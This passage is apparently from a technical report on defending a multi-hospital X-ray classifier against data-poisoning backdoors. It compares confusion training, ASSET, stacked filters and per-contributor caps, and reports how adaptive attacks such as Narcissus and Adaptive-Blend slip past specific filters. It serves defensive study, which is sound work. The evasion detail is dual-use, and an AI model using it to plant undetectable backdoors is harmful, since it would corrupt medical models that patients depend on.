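In 2025, Jia and colleagues still listed Adaptive-Blend among the attacks that bypass both 2018 filters, along with Wasserstein Backdoor, which uses a second network to generate its triggers. Wasserstein Backdoor needs access to the victim's training process, so a contributor who only supplies data to an attested enclave could not run it. This restriction matters because attackers who control training can make poisoned and clean representations completely indistinguishable. Qi and colleagues did not achieve this with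 their data-only attacks. When they fitted a boundary between the two groups using the true poisoned and clean labels, some difference remained, so a better detector could in principle find it.

### Training that makes poison separate

The replies to evasive poison differ mainly in what they need beyond the preliminary and final runs.

| Reply | Extra training | Trusted clean images | Can the enclave supply them? |
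|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | Repeated rounds, starting from the preliminary model | 2,000 by default, without labels | GPU time yes; images must come from outside or from automatic sifting |
| ASSET | A separate detector, plus a small network trained at each step | 1,000, without labels | Same as above |
| Several filters on one preliminary model | None | None for the 2018 filters | Yes |
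| Contribution cap | None | None | Yes, by counting files |

Confusion training, which gives trusted images random wrong labels, caught 96% of the poison in both adaptive attacks because it does not rely on poison forming a cluster. The attack success rates afterwards were 1.4% and 2.2%.

The method starts from the preliminary model, which the hospitals already pay for, and trains it for several rounds. After each round it drops the images that the model fits worst, so later rounds use less data. If the rounds added up to one full training run, they would add about 1.1 times the price of an unfiltered run.

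The number of trusted images matters more than the number of GPU-hours. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, confusion training deleted up to 21.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and caught only 84.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison. Accuracy stayed above 91%, but the same rate would delete about 10,000 of the hospitals' clean X-rays, and their rare cases are harder to replace. Confusion training also worked reliably with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

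In the confusion-training paper, Qi and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at their own method. One attack labels each image containing the trigger as the next class in order, so the label the backdoor produces depends on what the image shows. Another uses a rotation of the image as the trigger. Confusion training still caught 86.6% and 83.6% of the poison, respectively, and the attacks then worked less than 8% of the time. Qi and colleagues warn that the method has no mathematical guarantee and that stronger attacks may follow.

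Narcissus is such an attack. Confusion training caught none of its 25 poisoned images and deleted 5.5% of the clean ones. *ASSET* attributes this failure to the trigger's entanglement with the ordinary features of the target class, so the wrong labels used in confusion training probably erase both.

**ASSET** also changes the training, but with two opposing steps:

1. Adjust the detector to lower a loss on the trusted images.
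2. Adjust it to raise a loss on the suspect images.

The steps roughly cancel for clean images, because clean images resemble the trusted ones. Only the second step affects poison, so poisoned images end up with a high loss. If there is very little poison, the second step would mostly act on clean images, so ASSET first uses the preliminary model's outputs to pick the most suspicious images in each batch and applies the second step only to those.

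Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 95.8% of the poison on average, and never less than 90.7%, while deleting 1.5% of the clean images. Confusion training caught 83.5% and deleted 5.0%. In four fine-tuning tests, ASSET caught at least 95.2% of the poison, while spectral signatures averaged 46.7% and activation clustering 30.3%. The fine-tuning results matter if the hospitals fine-tune an existing model, because poisoned and clean representations overlap more when a model has already learned a lot. Neither of the adaptive attacks was among the seven, and the comparison comes from ASSET's own developers.

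### Where the trusted images come from

The hospitals could provide 2,000 trusted X-rays by having a radiologist at each one check 400. At 30 seconds per image, that would take each radiologist a little over three hours. However, the radiologists could not see the noise that Narcissus adds.

The dishonest hospital would also supply 400 of the trusted images. If some carried the trigger, confusion training would give them random labels and weaken the link between trigger and label it needs to detect. ASSET's two steps would partly cancel for poison too. To prevent this, the program could judge each hospital's data using only the other four hospitals' trusted images, which would mean running detection five times.

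That arrangement would be unfair to the honest hospital with the old scanner. Its images would differ from every trusted image, so ASSET's first step would do little to protect them, and confusion training might not make the model forget them. Both methods could then flag its X-rays of healthy patients as poison. The program could add public X-rays from similar scanners to the trusted set, if any exist.

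The enclave might be able to find trusted images by itself. Qi and colleagues cite work that sifts a small clean set out of poisoned data. This requires no vetting and reveals nothing to anyone. But an attacker who has read the sifting code could design poison to get past it, so the hospitals should test the sifting in the rehearsal as carefully as the filter.

### Combining filters

Running several filters helps only if they look for different things. On ResNet-20, spectral signatures caught 10.0% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE each caught 0%. Deleting every image that any of the four flagged would still leave at least 90% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, and at least 80% for Adaptive-Blend. All four filters assume that poison separates from clean data in the model's representations, and both attacks were designed to break that assumption.

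A filter that inspects the images themselves is a better complement. Qi and colleagues tested one that looks for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies, without using the backdoored model. On CIFAR-10 it caught 65.3% of Adaptive-Patch poison and 78.0% of Adaptive-Blend poison, with false positives of about 1%. On traffic signs it flagged over a third of the clean images, so the hospitals would need to test it on public X-rays first.

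Confusion training and ASSET are the most promising pair, since ASSET caught the attack that confusion training missed. They could share the preliminary model and the trusted images. Their average false positive rates suggest that if the program deleted everything either one flagged, the hospitals would lose at most about 6.5% of their clean X-rays, or roughly 3,200. The result could be worse on X-rays, and an attacker who knew both methods could try to design poison that evades both.

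### Limiting each contributor's share

A contribution cap is the easiest defense to verify, because the program only has to count the files that each hospital's key decrypts, but it cannot stop a small attack. ASSET reports that about 30 poisoned images left in CIFAR-10 could still give attack success rates above 30%, and Narcissus needed only 25 in total. If each contributor were limited to 24 images, collecting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take more than 2,000 contributors.

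A moderate cap also pushes attackers towards the amounts of poison that best evade the filters. Adaptive poison became easier to detect at around 1,000 mislabelled images, so a cap of 500 images would rule out only the attacks that the filters are more likely to catch.

Capping each hospital's share of the data is more useful against very large attacks, which can defeat the better detectors. In the ASSET experiments, confusion training missed 3,659 of 10,000 blended-image poisons, and it missed all 25,000 when half of the set was poisoned. If five hospitals contributed equally to a set of that size, a dishonest one could supply at most 10,000 images, so a cap of one fifth would rule out the larger attack but not the smaller one.

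A cap for each class would also better justify the size limit in activation clustering. If no hospital may supply more than 6,000 of the 30,000 "clear" images, one attacker's poison cannot exceed 20% of the class. A size limit of 20% would then flag any poison that formed its own cluster, and it would stay below the 30% at which clean classes have split.

Spectral signatures would gain little with only five hospitals. A bound of 6,000 poisoned images would mean deleting 9,000 from each class, or 45% of the "pneumonia" X-rays. With 50 clinics that each supply 2% of a class, the bound for "clear" would be 600, and the filter would delete 900 images. The attacker could exceed that bound by compromising several clinics or registering under several names, so the hospitals would have to verify each contributor's identity before issuing a key.
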